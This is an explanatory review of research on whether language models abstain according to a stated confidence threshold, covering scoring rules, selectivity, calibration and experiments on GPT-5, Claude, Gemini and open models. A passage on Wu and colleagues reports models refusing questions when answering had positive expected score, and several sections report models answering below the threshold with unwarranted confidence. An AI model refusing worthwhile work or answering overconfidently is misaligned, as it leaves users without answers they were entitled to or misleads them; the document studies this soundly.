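# Do language models become more selective when told to answer only above a confidence threshold?

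## What does it mean to answer only when sure?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces an answer to almost any factual question. Some of these answers are false but read just like the true ones; researchers call them hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". It is hard to get a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, and simply asking it to may not be enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

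At most one of three different dates can be right, so the replies alone show that the model did not reliably know the answer. But the request was also vague. "If you know" doesn't specify how sure the model must be, and people require different levels of certainty for a pub quiz and a prescription. A prompt can remove the vagueness by giving a number, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain. The 75% is the stated threshold, written t. Obeying such an instruction takes more than abstaining often.

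### The answering rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points (the error penalty). If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays exactly when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty for any threshold, L = t/(1 − t). For example, answers that are 75% likely to be right average three right for every one wrong, so they break even when the penalty for one error equals the reward for three correct answers.

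| Threshold t | Error penalty L | Expected points from answering at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving in the first two rows but not in the last. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making, so tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

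Giving partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining when p > t, as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this reward scale to the penalty scale, where a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used the reward scale in their experiments because it is simpler to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, one should guess only when more than 75% likely to be right. The choice of scale affects how large a result looks. Any gain over never answering is multiplied by 1 − t on the reward scale, so at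 t = 0.9 it looks a tenth as big as on the penalty scale.

The rule is decades older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem and considered how to minimise errors for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss of the best available prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 1 − t. The expected loss of answering is 1 − p, so one answers when 1 − p is below 1 − t, which is again p > t. When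 p = t, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, so the expected score is the same whether the instruction reads "more than 75%" or "at least 75%".

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in each question, by appending a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and goes on to give the points for errors, correct answers and "I don't know". Some exams have long included penalties for wrong answers (the American SAT once did, and the paper also lists several Indian entrance exams), and candidates know the penalty beforehand. In hallucination research, graders had mostly applied penalties afterwards without mentioning them in the question. The *Nature* paper calls a question that includes the rule an "open rubric"; the rule itself is called a stated scoring rule here. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of open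 models, reuses the *Nature* template and prints the wording. At t = 0.75 the prompt includes "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and a note that abstention earns 75% credit. At t = 0 it includes "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

The 2025 paper credits a forerunner of this idea. Six months earlier, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used prompts for multiple-choice questions that listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible. The model has to work out the threshold from those points. If a correct answer earns *a* points and an error loses *b*, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The two high-risk settings, +1 against −8 and +1 against −4, imply thresholds of about 0.89 and 0.8. The low-risk settings, +4 against −1 and +8 against −1, imply 0.2 and about 0.11. With four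 options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, which is above both low-risk thresholds, so a model should never refuse in those settings.

The rule is worth stating because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up load limit for an elevator might do a great deal, and a model with no information about the harm can only apply the same policy to every case. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the threshold is hidden, no one model can be best at all thresholds unless it is always right, but one model can be if the prompt gives the threshold. The drawback, they concede in the *Nature* version, is that people seldom specify a confidence threshold when they ask a real question.

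### One hundred questions

An example model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer all of them. The penalty is L = 3, so t = 0.75. Here are four things the model might do. The figures for random abstention are averages.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 60% |
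| Abstain on a random 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 − 60 = −30 | 60% |
| Answer a well-chosen 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 − 15 = +30 | 90% |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | none |

The score of 0 in the last row is the baseline for answering "I don't know" to every question. A model that scores below 0 has done worse than this baseline under the stated penalty for errors.

Random abstention deserves a closer look. It gains 30 points over answering everything, and it does so without any information about which answers are wrong. The reason is that the model's average answer, 60% likely to be right, is a losing bet at t = 0.75 and costs 0.6 points on average, so dropping any answer at all saves money. Moon gives an identity that makes this general. On the penalty scale, the score per question is

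coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t),

where coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Both policies that answer 50 questions have a coverage of 50%. Coverage only magnifies the gain or loss; its sign depends on whether accuracy among the answers exceeds t. Random abstention leaves accuracy at 60%, so the score can creep up towards zero as coverage falls but can never pass it. An improved score under a penalty is therefore no proof that a model has become better at choosing what to answer.

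Research on classifiers that may abstain has long distinguished between these two things. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference, describes such a system by its risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage. In the example, random abstention gives a flat line at 40% errors, while the 50 well-chosen answers have an error rate of 10%.

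Selectivity is the extent to which a model's abstentions fall on questions it would have got wrong, not how often it abstains. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts meant to improve abstention, provides a convenient measure, which is the share of errors the model withholds minus the share of correct answers it withholds. The random policy withholds 20 of the 40 errors and 30 of the 60 correct answers, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The selective policy withholds 35 of the 40 errors (0.875) and 15 of the 60 correct answers (0.25), so it scores 0.625. A perfect policy would withhold all 40 errors and no correct answers, and score 1. Answering everything and never answering both score 0, because neither separates right answers from wrong ones. A negative score would mean that the model withholds a larger share of its correct answers than of its errors.

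Computing this measure requires knowing what the model would have answered on the questions where it abstained. Zong and colleagues first let the model answer or abstain, then prompt it for a best guess after each abstention. Moon collects the forced answers with a separate prompt that forbids abstention. Both methods are imperfect because a model may answer differently when forced than when free to abstain, in which case the measure partly reflects an answer that nobody would have seen. Still, without forced answers, researchers can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything and happens to be right on the few questions it answers.

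The "75% sure" threshold applies to each answer separately, not to the overall share of answers that are right. Of the 50 questions that the selective policy declines, the model would have got 15 right, or 30%. Suppose it now answers ten of these as well and gets 3 right and 7 wrong. It then has 48 right out of 60, an accuracy of 80%, and its score of 48 − 36 = +12 is still better than never answering. But the ten extra answers lost 18 points, and if the model was only 30% sure of each, it broke the instruction every time.

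The other reading is also a sensible aim, and Franc and colleagues treat it as the separate problem of answering as much as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a target. They prove that the best policy in both problems sets a cut-off on the probability of error, but the cut-off differs. A model that only had to keep its average accuracy at 75% could answer 16 of the declined questions and still meet that target. So high accuracy among the answers, even above t, does not by itself show that a model followed the threshold.

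### What following the threshold requires

Moon breaks the task into three requirements. The model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with t, so that a different t can lead to a different decision. Wu and colleagues had already divided the task in a similar way, into answering the question, estimating confidence, and reasoning about expected points. Their prompt gave the model the option to abstain by answering with the letter N.

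The division matters because different faults can produce the same bad score. The model that answers all 100 questions and scores −60 may be working under a format that doesn't allow abstention. It may assign 95% confidence to every answer. Or it may have excellent confidence estimates but not use them to decide whether to answer. Similarly, an instruction that specifies the abstention reply can make a model abstain more often without changing its estimates or how it uses the threshold.

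A model doesn't need a very accurate estimate of its chance of being correct to follow a single threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this for Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.8. Once the probability is known to be above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The model doesn't have to report a number either. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that gives the most useful reply of which it is at least t confident, and they suggest auditing this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. But a prompt can state any t, and to follow all of them a model needs something close to a probability rather than a single yes-or-no signal.

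### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated, poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or both. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well when it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Three versions of the 100-question model show how either problem can occur without the other. Each version correctly compares its confidence with t = 0.75, and only the confidence differs.

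| Confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | What happens at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | perfect | none | abstains on everything: 0 |
| 90% on the well-chosen 50, 30% on the rest | perfect | good | answers the 50: +30 |
| 99% on the well-chosen 50, 95% on the rest | poor | equally good | answers everything: −60 |

The model in the top row is right 60% of the time and 60% confident in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Several recent papers warn of this case. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives an example with 30% accuracy and 30% confidence throughout. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error, and *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same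 objection to relying on calibration error alone. If a user sets a threshold t, the model in the top row answers every question when t is below 0.6 and none when t is above it.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is 0 in the first two rows. In the last row, the gap is 9 points for half of the questions and 65 for the other half, an average of 37. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Uniform confidence gives 0.5, the value for pure chance. The other two versions both reach about 0.81 because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, and they rank them the same way.

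*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found good ranking but bad calibration in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its level was far off. In principle, bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. Given enough questions with known answers, someone could discover that "99%" means 90% and "95%" means 30%, and correct the figures. No such correction can produce a ranking from a model that reports 60% for everything. But a model that has to follow the instruction without outside correction needs both good ranking and good calibration, because t is an absolute number and a ranking alone cannot place the cut-off.

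Even both together are not enough if the model does not act on them. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it hallucinates on every question. They also describe a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence, which has the worst possible calibration and never hallucinates. A model's confidence report and its decision to answer are separate outputs, so testing the report does not show whether the model answers only when it should.

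### What a compliant model cannot do

Moon reserves the term "threshold-compliant" for a model that answers whenever it puts its chance of being right above t, and abstains in every other case. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the definition does not yield a test as it stands. It does have consequences that anyone can check by asking the same questions at several thresholds:

- Coverage cannot rise as t rises.
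- No question that the model declines at one threshold can get an answer at a higher one.

An estimate that doesn't clear 0.5 can't clear 0.9, so a model that declines a question at the lower threshold should also decline it at the higher one. If it follows this rule on every question, its coverage can't rise as the threshold does. Checking single questions is stricter than checking coverage. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model answers questions 1 to 50 at t = 0.5 and questions 51 to 90 at t = 0.9. Its coverage falls from 50% to 40%, as it should, but all forty questions it answers at the higher threshold are ones it declined at the lower one.

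The version of the example model with 90% and 30% confidence answers all 100 questions at t = 0.2, the same 50 at 0.5 and 0.75, and none at 0.95. At exactly 0.9, answering those 50 has an expected value of zero (45 right, 5 wrong at 9 points each), the same as abstaining. Threshold responsiveness, meaning how much the decision to answer changes when only the stated threshold changes, is zero between 0.5 and 0.75. The model is still fully compliant, because none of its confidence estimates fall between those two thresholds. Flat coverage is suspicious only when there is reason to think that some estimates lie between the thresholds being compared.

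A model must pass the checks to comply, but passing them is far from sufficient. A model that never answers passes them, and so does one that answers the same random 50 questions whatever the threshold, which gives it a selectivity of zero.

Failing them is more informative, but this also assumes that the model's estimates don't depend on t, and they might. A high threshold could lead a model to reason for longer before replying and become justifiably confident of an answer it had declined at a lower threshold. Noise in the decisions can also produce reversals. Moon therefore counts reversals as decisions that no fixed set of estimates could explain, not as a failure rate.

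## Do leading models abstain more when the stated threshold rises?

Three studies of commercial and large open models disagree about whether abstention rises with the stated threshold. In the *Nature* experiments of Kalai and colleagues, abstention rose almost every time the threshold did, but not by enough. At the two higher thresholds, all four models would have scored better by never answering. A second team told models they would lose up to 100 points per error, and abstention barely changed. In the third study, telling models the payoffs hardly improved their scores until the researchers split the decision across several prompts.

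### Rising abstention on short factual questions

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model was tested on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, which each have one accepted answer, at stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A language model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Replies graded as not attempted count as abstentions. This grade is based on the content of the reply, not on whether the model says it is abstaining.

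Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. A rise from t = 0 to t = 0.5 is weak evidence that models respond to the number, because the prompt at t = 0 also forbids abstention. Only the number changes between 0.5 and 0.9, so a rise there is a response to the number.

The scores are less encouraging. The table gives points per question on the penalty scale, where a model that never answers scores 0. For the first column, the graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. Moon reproduces the figures for the two higher penalties.

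| Model | L = 1, rule hidden | L = 1, rule stated | L = 3, rule stated | L = 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At L = 1, all four models scored higher when they could see the rule, and random abstention can't explain the gain. Their scores were already positive with the rule hidden, so they gave more right answers than wrong ones, and dropping answers at random would have lowered their scores. To score higher, a model had to withhold mostly wrong answers, answer more questions and get most of the extra ones right, or give better answers. The first is the selectivity the rule is meant to produce, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from it.

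At L = 3 and L = 9 (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), all four models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at L = 3, just below zero, and the worst at L = 9. Moon gave four small open models 200 similar questions under the same protocol. They also scored below zero at both thresholds, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, so not all models show even a modest response to the stated threshold.

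Models follow instructions to always guess much more closely than they follow stated confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, declined to answer 63.2% of questions by default. When one sentence in the prompt told it never to abstain, that share fell to 1.5%, so it could evidently produce an answer to nearly all the questions it had been declining.

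"Never abstain" is easier to follow than "abstain below 90%" because it asks for the same action on every question, while the threshold requires a separate judgement on each one. The near-perfect compliance with the first instruction shows that prompts can change how often models abstain. The difficulty is getting them to abstain the right amount and on the right questions.

### Flat abstention under penalties of up to 100

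Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with a procedure they call RiskEval. The five commercial models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The five open models were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next in reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning.

The questions came from three tests of very different difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has extremely hard questions written by experts, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The team used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed set of 128 questions from each of the other two. One model call produced the reply, another extracted the answer and the stated confidence, and a third judged whether the answer was correct.

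The prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN", and deducted a stated number of points, up to 100, for an error. It did not state the confidence threshold, so a model had to work out that it should be 91% certain before answering when the penalty was 10, and 99% certain when the penalty was 100.

Abstention rates hardly changed as the stated threshold rose. The models kept answering almost all the questions, even on HLE, where most models were usually wrong. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. On the resulting reward scale, an abstention scores 0 and an error loses at most 0.99 points. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, HLE scores ranged from −0.52 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.86 for Gemma 3n. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −0.85, so it must have answered at least 86% of the HLE questions.

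The evidence that models fail to respond to the threshold comes mainly from the two harder tests, GPQA Diamond and especially HLE. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models scored slightly above zero at the high penalties. They made so few mistakes that answering nearly everything was close to the best policy, so a flat abstention curve would be expected. On GPQA Diamond, all ten scored below zero, from −0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Gemma 3n. A sample of 128 questions may be too small to detect a change of a few percentage points in abstention, but it is large enough to detect the mass abstention that a 99% threshold requires of a model that is usually wrong.

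Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models just needed explicit instructions. They added "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN", and advised abstaining when not confident enough, to avoid the penalty. The abstention curves were nearly identical without these instructions. Applying a rule to the models' stated confidence afterwards would have reduced the losses of all ten on HLE, so the models had some useful information that they weren't using.

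The test makes it unlikely that the models had merely overlooked the option to abstain. The team goes further and concludes that the tendency to answer is a deep behavioural prior that simple prompting cannot easily override. That is a lot to infer from one added passage, which still didn't tell the models how confident was "enough". Both versions of the prompt also included the request "Provide your best answer in your own words", which partly conflicts with the option to abstain. An explicit threshold, or a prompt without that request, might have worked better.

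### Splitting the decision into steps

The experiments of Wu and colleagues are older, from March 2025, but they say more about where the decision goes wrong. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on multiple-choice questions: 1,273 from medical licensing exams (MedQA), 1,531 from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 448 from GPQA. They compared four ways of asking:

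- The plain prompt asked for an answer and didn't mention payoffs.
- The informed prompt stated the payoffs and offered the option to refuse.
- The stepwise prompt also told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and then weigh the payoffs, all in one reply.
- The chained version gave each of these three tasks to a separate call and passed the result to the next.

The table gives the average score of the six models when a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 8, which implies a threshold of 0.89. Each figure also averages over three phrasings of the prompt.

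| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Informed | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Stepwise | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Chained | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs helped only slightly, as did listing the steps within one prompt. Chaining the steps across separate calls helped much more, but on average it brought the models above the always-abstain baseline only on MMLU, and barely. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, showed the same pattern on GPQA. With the plain prompt, o3-mini scored −1.69, compared with −1.74 when told the payoffs and −0.52 with chaining. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68, −1.41 and −0.23 under the same three conditions.

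Models can score better without responding to the size of the penalty, but GPT-4o's published scores show that it did respond. On GPQA, its chained version scored −1.12 when the penalty for an error was 4 points and −0.05 when it was 8. These scores are possible only if it gave wrong answers to at least 28% of the questions at the lower penalty and at most 12% at the higher one. The first call in the chain used the plain prompt in both cases, with decoding set to be as repeatable as possible, so the answers it produced should have been about the same. GPT-4o therefore withheld more of them at the higher penalty. With the informed prompt, it still got at least 40% of the questions wrong at that penalty.

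A model from 2024 could abstain much more as the implied threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.89, if it decided whether to answer separately from answering. Wu and colleagues think that models have the skills they need but fail to combine them in one pass. To check this, they tested the last step alone, as a gamble with four options and no question to answer or confidence to estimate. In one setting, a correct choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused 93–99% of these gambles, but only 6–42% of GPQA questions with the same payoffs.

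Bad confidence estimates can't explain the result of that comparison, because when a right answer earns nothing, even a model that is certain of its answer has no reason to give it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models fail to combine skills or tend to answer any question that has an answer, since either would explain the result equally well.

Models also refused questions when answering was the better choice. In one sample reply from the study, the model put its confidence at 95% but reasoned, without doing the calculation, that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1. Answering would have gained 0.55 points on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8). Models refused some questions even when a blind guess would gain points on average, and chaining made this worse. With 4 points for a correct answer and 1 lost for an error, the average MedQA score fell from 0.77 with the plain prompt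 to 0.74 with chaining. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering the option to refuse when guessing has a positive expected score.

### Why one curve rises and another stays flat

The *Nature* experiments and RiskEval differ in several ways, and no study has varied these one at a time on the same large models. There is some evidence about the effect of each difference.

Model size may explain some of the difference between these results, but it can't explain all of it. Kalai and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies, while the commercial models in RiskEval were all smaller, cheaper versions. But RiskEval also included large open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were flagships when Wu and colleagues found that they barely responded to payoffs in a single prompt. Moon tested small open models and found that the larger model in a family sometimes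 responded more to the threshold in an artificial test that supplied the probability, but its abstention on real questions still hardly changed. The models in the *Nature* paper were also newer than those Wu and colleagues tested, and no one has separated the effect of size from that of more recent training.

The questions also differ. SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model remembers a fact, while HLE and GPQA questions often require reasoning, which ends in an answer whether or not it is sound. Multiple-choice questions also give the model plausible answers to choose from. Both features could encourage models to answer, but the multiple-choice format alone doesn't stop them from responding to the threshold, because GPT-4o did so on GPQA when it decided whether to answer in a separate call.

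Default abstention varies widely, even for one model. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions in the *Nature* experiments, but only 3% when Zong and colleagues simply asked it to answer questions from PopQA, which emphasises obscure facts. It was also one of the models that answered nearly everything in RiskEval. The default rate therefore depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model, and it affects how visible a response to the threshold is. If a higher threshold multiplies the odds of abstaining by 1.5, a model that abstained on 40% of questions will now abstain on 50%, but one that abstained on 1% will only reach 1.5%, which looks flat on a graph. A flat curve and a rising one may therefore reflect equally strong responses to the threshold, although the RiskEval models still abstained too little, since they needed to abstain on most HLE questions.

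The difference in wording has the most direct evidence. The *Nature* prompts state the threshold as a probability and use the same number as the credit for abstaining. RiskEval states a penalty for errors, gives no credit for abstaining, and leaves the model to derive the probability. Zong and colleagues varied the two kinds of payoff separately for GPT-5-mini and found it far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Their usual payoffs were +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and +0.4 for abstaining, which imply a threshold of 0.7. Raising the penalty to 100 lifts the threshold to 0.994, but this had much less effect than raising the abstention reward to 40, which makes answering pointless. This is consistent with abstention rising with the threshold in the *Nature* experiments and staying flat in RiskEval.

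Moon rewrote the *Nature* rule as point penalties for small open models at t = 0.75, keeping the explicit "75%". Average abstention was 24%, compared with 20% under the original rule, so changing rewards to penalties made little difference when both versions stated the probability. Whether the prompt states the probability at all may matter more, but nobody has run that comparison on the large models.

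*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows how much wording can change a single model's results. The study's prompt told GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen to estimate their chance of being correct without writing the estimate down, and to answer a four-option question only if the estimate exceeded a stated threshold. According to Moon, the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right rate. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which is too often because blind guessing is right 25% of the time.

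The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% beyond that. The researchers then tried 20 other prompts at a threshold of 100%, which no answer can exceed, so a model following the instructions should always abstain. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions. The researchers kept the prompt with the highest abstention rate, in which the model abstained by choosing a fifth option to ask a more capable model for help.

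With the first prompt the team tried, Gemma's abstention rate barely changed as the stated threshold rose. The team chose the prompt that produced the most abstention, so the result describes Gemma under favourable wording, not under whatever a user happens to write. Still, the result is evidence against reading RiskEval's flat curves as a fixed limit of the models. RiskEval's request for a "best answer" is a particularly plausible cause of the flatness, since the instruction that nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions in the *Nature* experiments also asked for a "best guess". No one has tested whether removing the phrase would make the curves rise.

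How researchers count abstentions could also contribute. The SimpleQA grader can count a reply as not attempted even when the model never says that it is abstaining. RiskEval extracts a final answer and records an abstention if the model declined to give one. A hedged reply that names a likely answer could therefore count as an abstention in one study and an answer in the other. Moon found that changing the grading rule greatly changed the abstention rates of some small open models. The studies of large models don't report such a comparison.

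### More cautious but still overconfident

A model can abstain more as the threshold rises and still score below zero. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. At t = 0.75 it answers 80, getting 56 right and 24 wrong, and scores 56 − (3 × 24) = −16. At t = 0.9 it answers 60, getting 47 right and 13 wrong, and scores 47 − (9 × 13) = −70.

The model abstains more at the higher threshold and chooses sensibly which answers to withhold. The 20 extra answers it withholds are 11 of its 24 errors and only 9 of its 56 correct answers, so accuracy among the rest rises from 70% to 78%. If it had ignored the new threshold, it would have scored 56 − 216 = −160, which is 90 points lower than its actual score. Its score is still lower than before because each error now loses three times as many points. To break even with 60 answers at this penalty, it would need 54 correct.

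For the same reason, Claude Opus 4.5's fall from −0.20 at L = 3 to −1.01 at L = 9 doesn't mean it grew less careful. Part of the fall comes from the scale. Expressed as rewards, Claude does worse than never answering by 0.05 at L = 3 and by 0.10 at L = 9. Gemini 3 Pro's gap grows much more, from about 0.01 to 0.15.

The scores also put an upper limit on the accuracy of the answers. Under Moon's identity linking score, coverage and accuracy, the highest accuracy possible for a given negative score occurs if the model answered every question, and any abstention means accuracy was lower. The last column shows the error penalty at which a model's answers at t = 0.9 would break even if their accuracy were at this upper limit.

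| Model | Highest possible accuracy at t = 0.75 | Highest possible accuracy at t = 0.9 | Highest break-even penalty for the answers at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 75% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 77% | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 71% | 78% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 80% | 4.0 |

When told to answer only if at least 90% sure, each of the four models was right on at most about 80% of the questions it answered. Each gave wrong answers to more than 480 of the 4,326 questions, or at least 11%. The models were overconfident in the sense that they answered when their chance of being right was below the threshold. We can't tell from the scores whether they overestimated that chance or estimated it well and answered anyway.

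The rule at t = 0.9 suits a user for whom one error cancels out nine correct answers. At best, the models' answers as a set were worth having only if an error cancelled out no more than three or four correct ones.

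## Does the number matter, or only the invitation to abstain?

A prompt that says "abstain if you are less than 75% sure" contains both a number and an invitation to abstain. A model can respond to the invitation alone, by treating "I don't know" as an acceptable reply and using it more often. To use the number, it has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that with 75%. Either response can raise abstention, so comparing prompts with and without the instruction doesn't show which one occurred. To distinguish them, an experiment has to vary the number and the wording independently.

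### Changing each separately

Moon did both with the same questions. The main models were OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon tested three published checkpoints of each model (versions saved at different points in post-training), 12 in all, and added eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters as an exploratory comparison.

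To compare number and wording, Moon used 250 short factual questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 250 from PopQA, half of the full set of 1,000, which was also split evenly between the two. Moon asked each question without a rule and with the *Nature* rule at t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Each of these four prompts also had a second version that added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240.

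The table gives abstention rates in per cent, without the extra line and then with it.

| Stated rule | Mean of 12 checkpoints | OLMo 3 7B | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 → 54 | 12 → 58 | 2 → 23 | 6 → 90 | 10 → 53 | 6 → 18 |
| t = 0.5 | 24 → 93 | 80 → 97 | 8 → 82 | 40 → 97 | 53 → 88 | 17 → 38 |
| t = 0.75 | 20 → 91 | 70 → 97 | 4 → 76 | 36 → 98 | 54 → 89 | 16 → 40 |
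| t = 0.9 | 19 → 92 | 68 → 98 | 3 → 78 | 37 → 98 | 59 → 92 | 14 → 41 |

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, adding the line that names abstention as an option raised mean abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval for the change −1.2 to −0.4) and by 5.5 points without it. Before collecting these data, Moon had committed to the hypothesis that abstention would rise with t when the prompt included the line.

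The models abstained more when given a rule about abstaining, but the number in the rule had hardly any effect. Adding the rule at t = 0.5 raised mean abstention from 4% to 24% without the line, and from 54% to 93% with it.

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it had plenty of room without the line, and there it fell. With the line, four of the exploratory models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. A compliant model would show so small a rise only if almost none of its confidence estimates lay between 50% and 90%.

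That is possible in principle, and for some checkpoints the flat rate near the ceiling may reflect truly low confidence. With the line, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When forced to answer those 483, it got only 32% right. If it couldn't tell which ones it would get right, it was correct to decline them all. Flat abstention with the line therefore does not prove by itself that a model ignored the number. The fall without the line is harder to explain this way.

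These results show that a model can abstain on nine in ten questions under a stated threshold without using the threshold. They come from small and medium-sized open models answering short factual questions, and Moon varied the number in only these two formats. They don't overturn the rise that Kalai and colleagues found in four flagship models.

### Decisions that no fixed belief explains

Moon also ran the rule without the extra line at 0.95 and 0.99, which gives five decisions per question to answer or abstain. These can form 32 patterns, but a model that follows the rule and whose estimates stay fixed can produce only six: answering at none of the thresholds, at the lowest one, at the lowest two, and so on up to all five.

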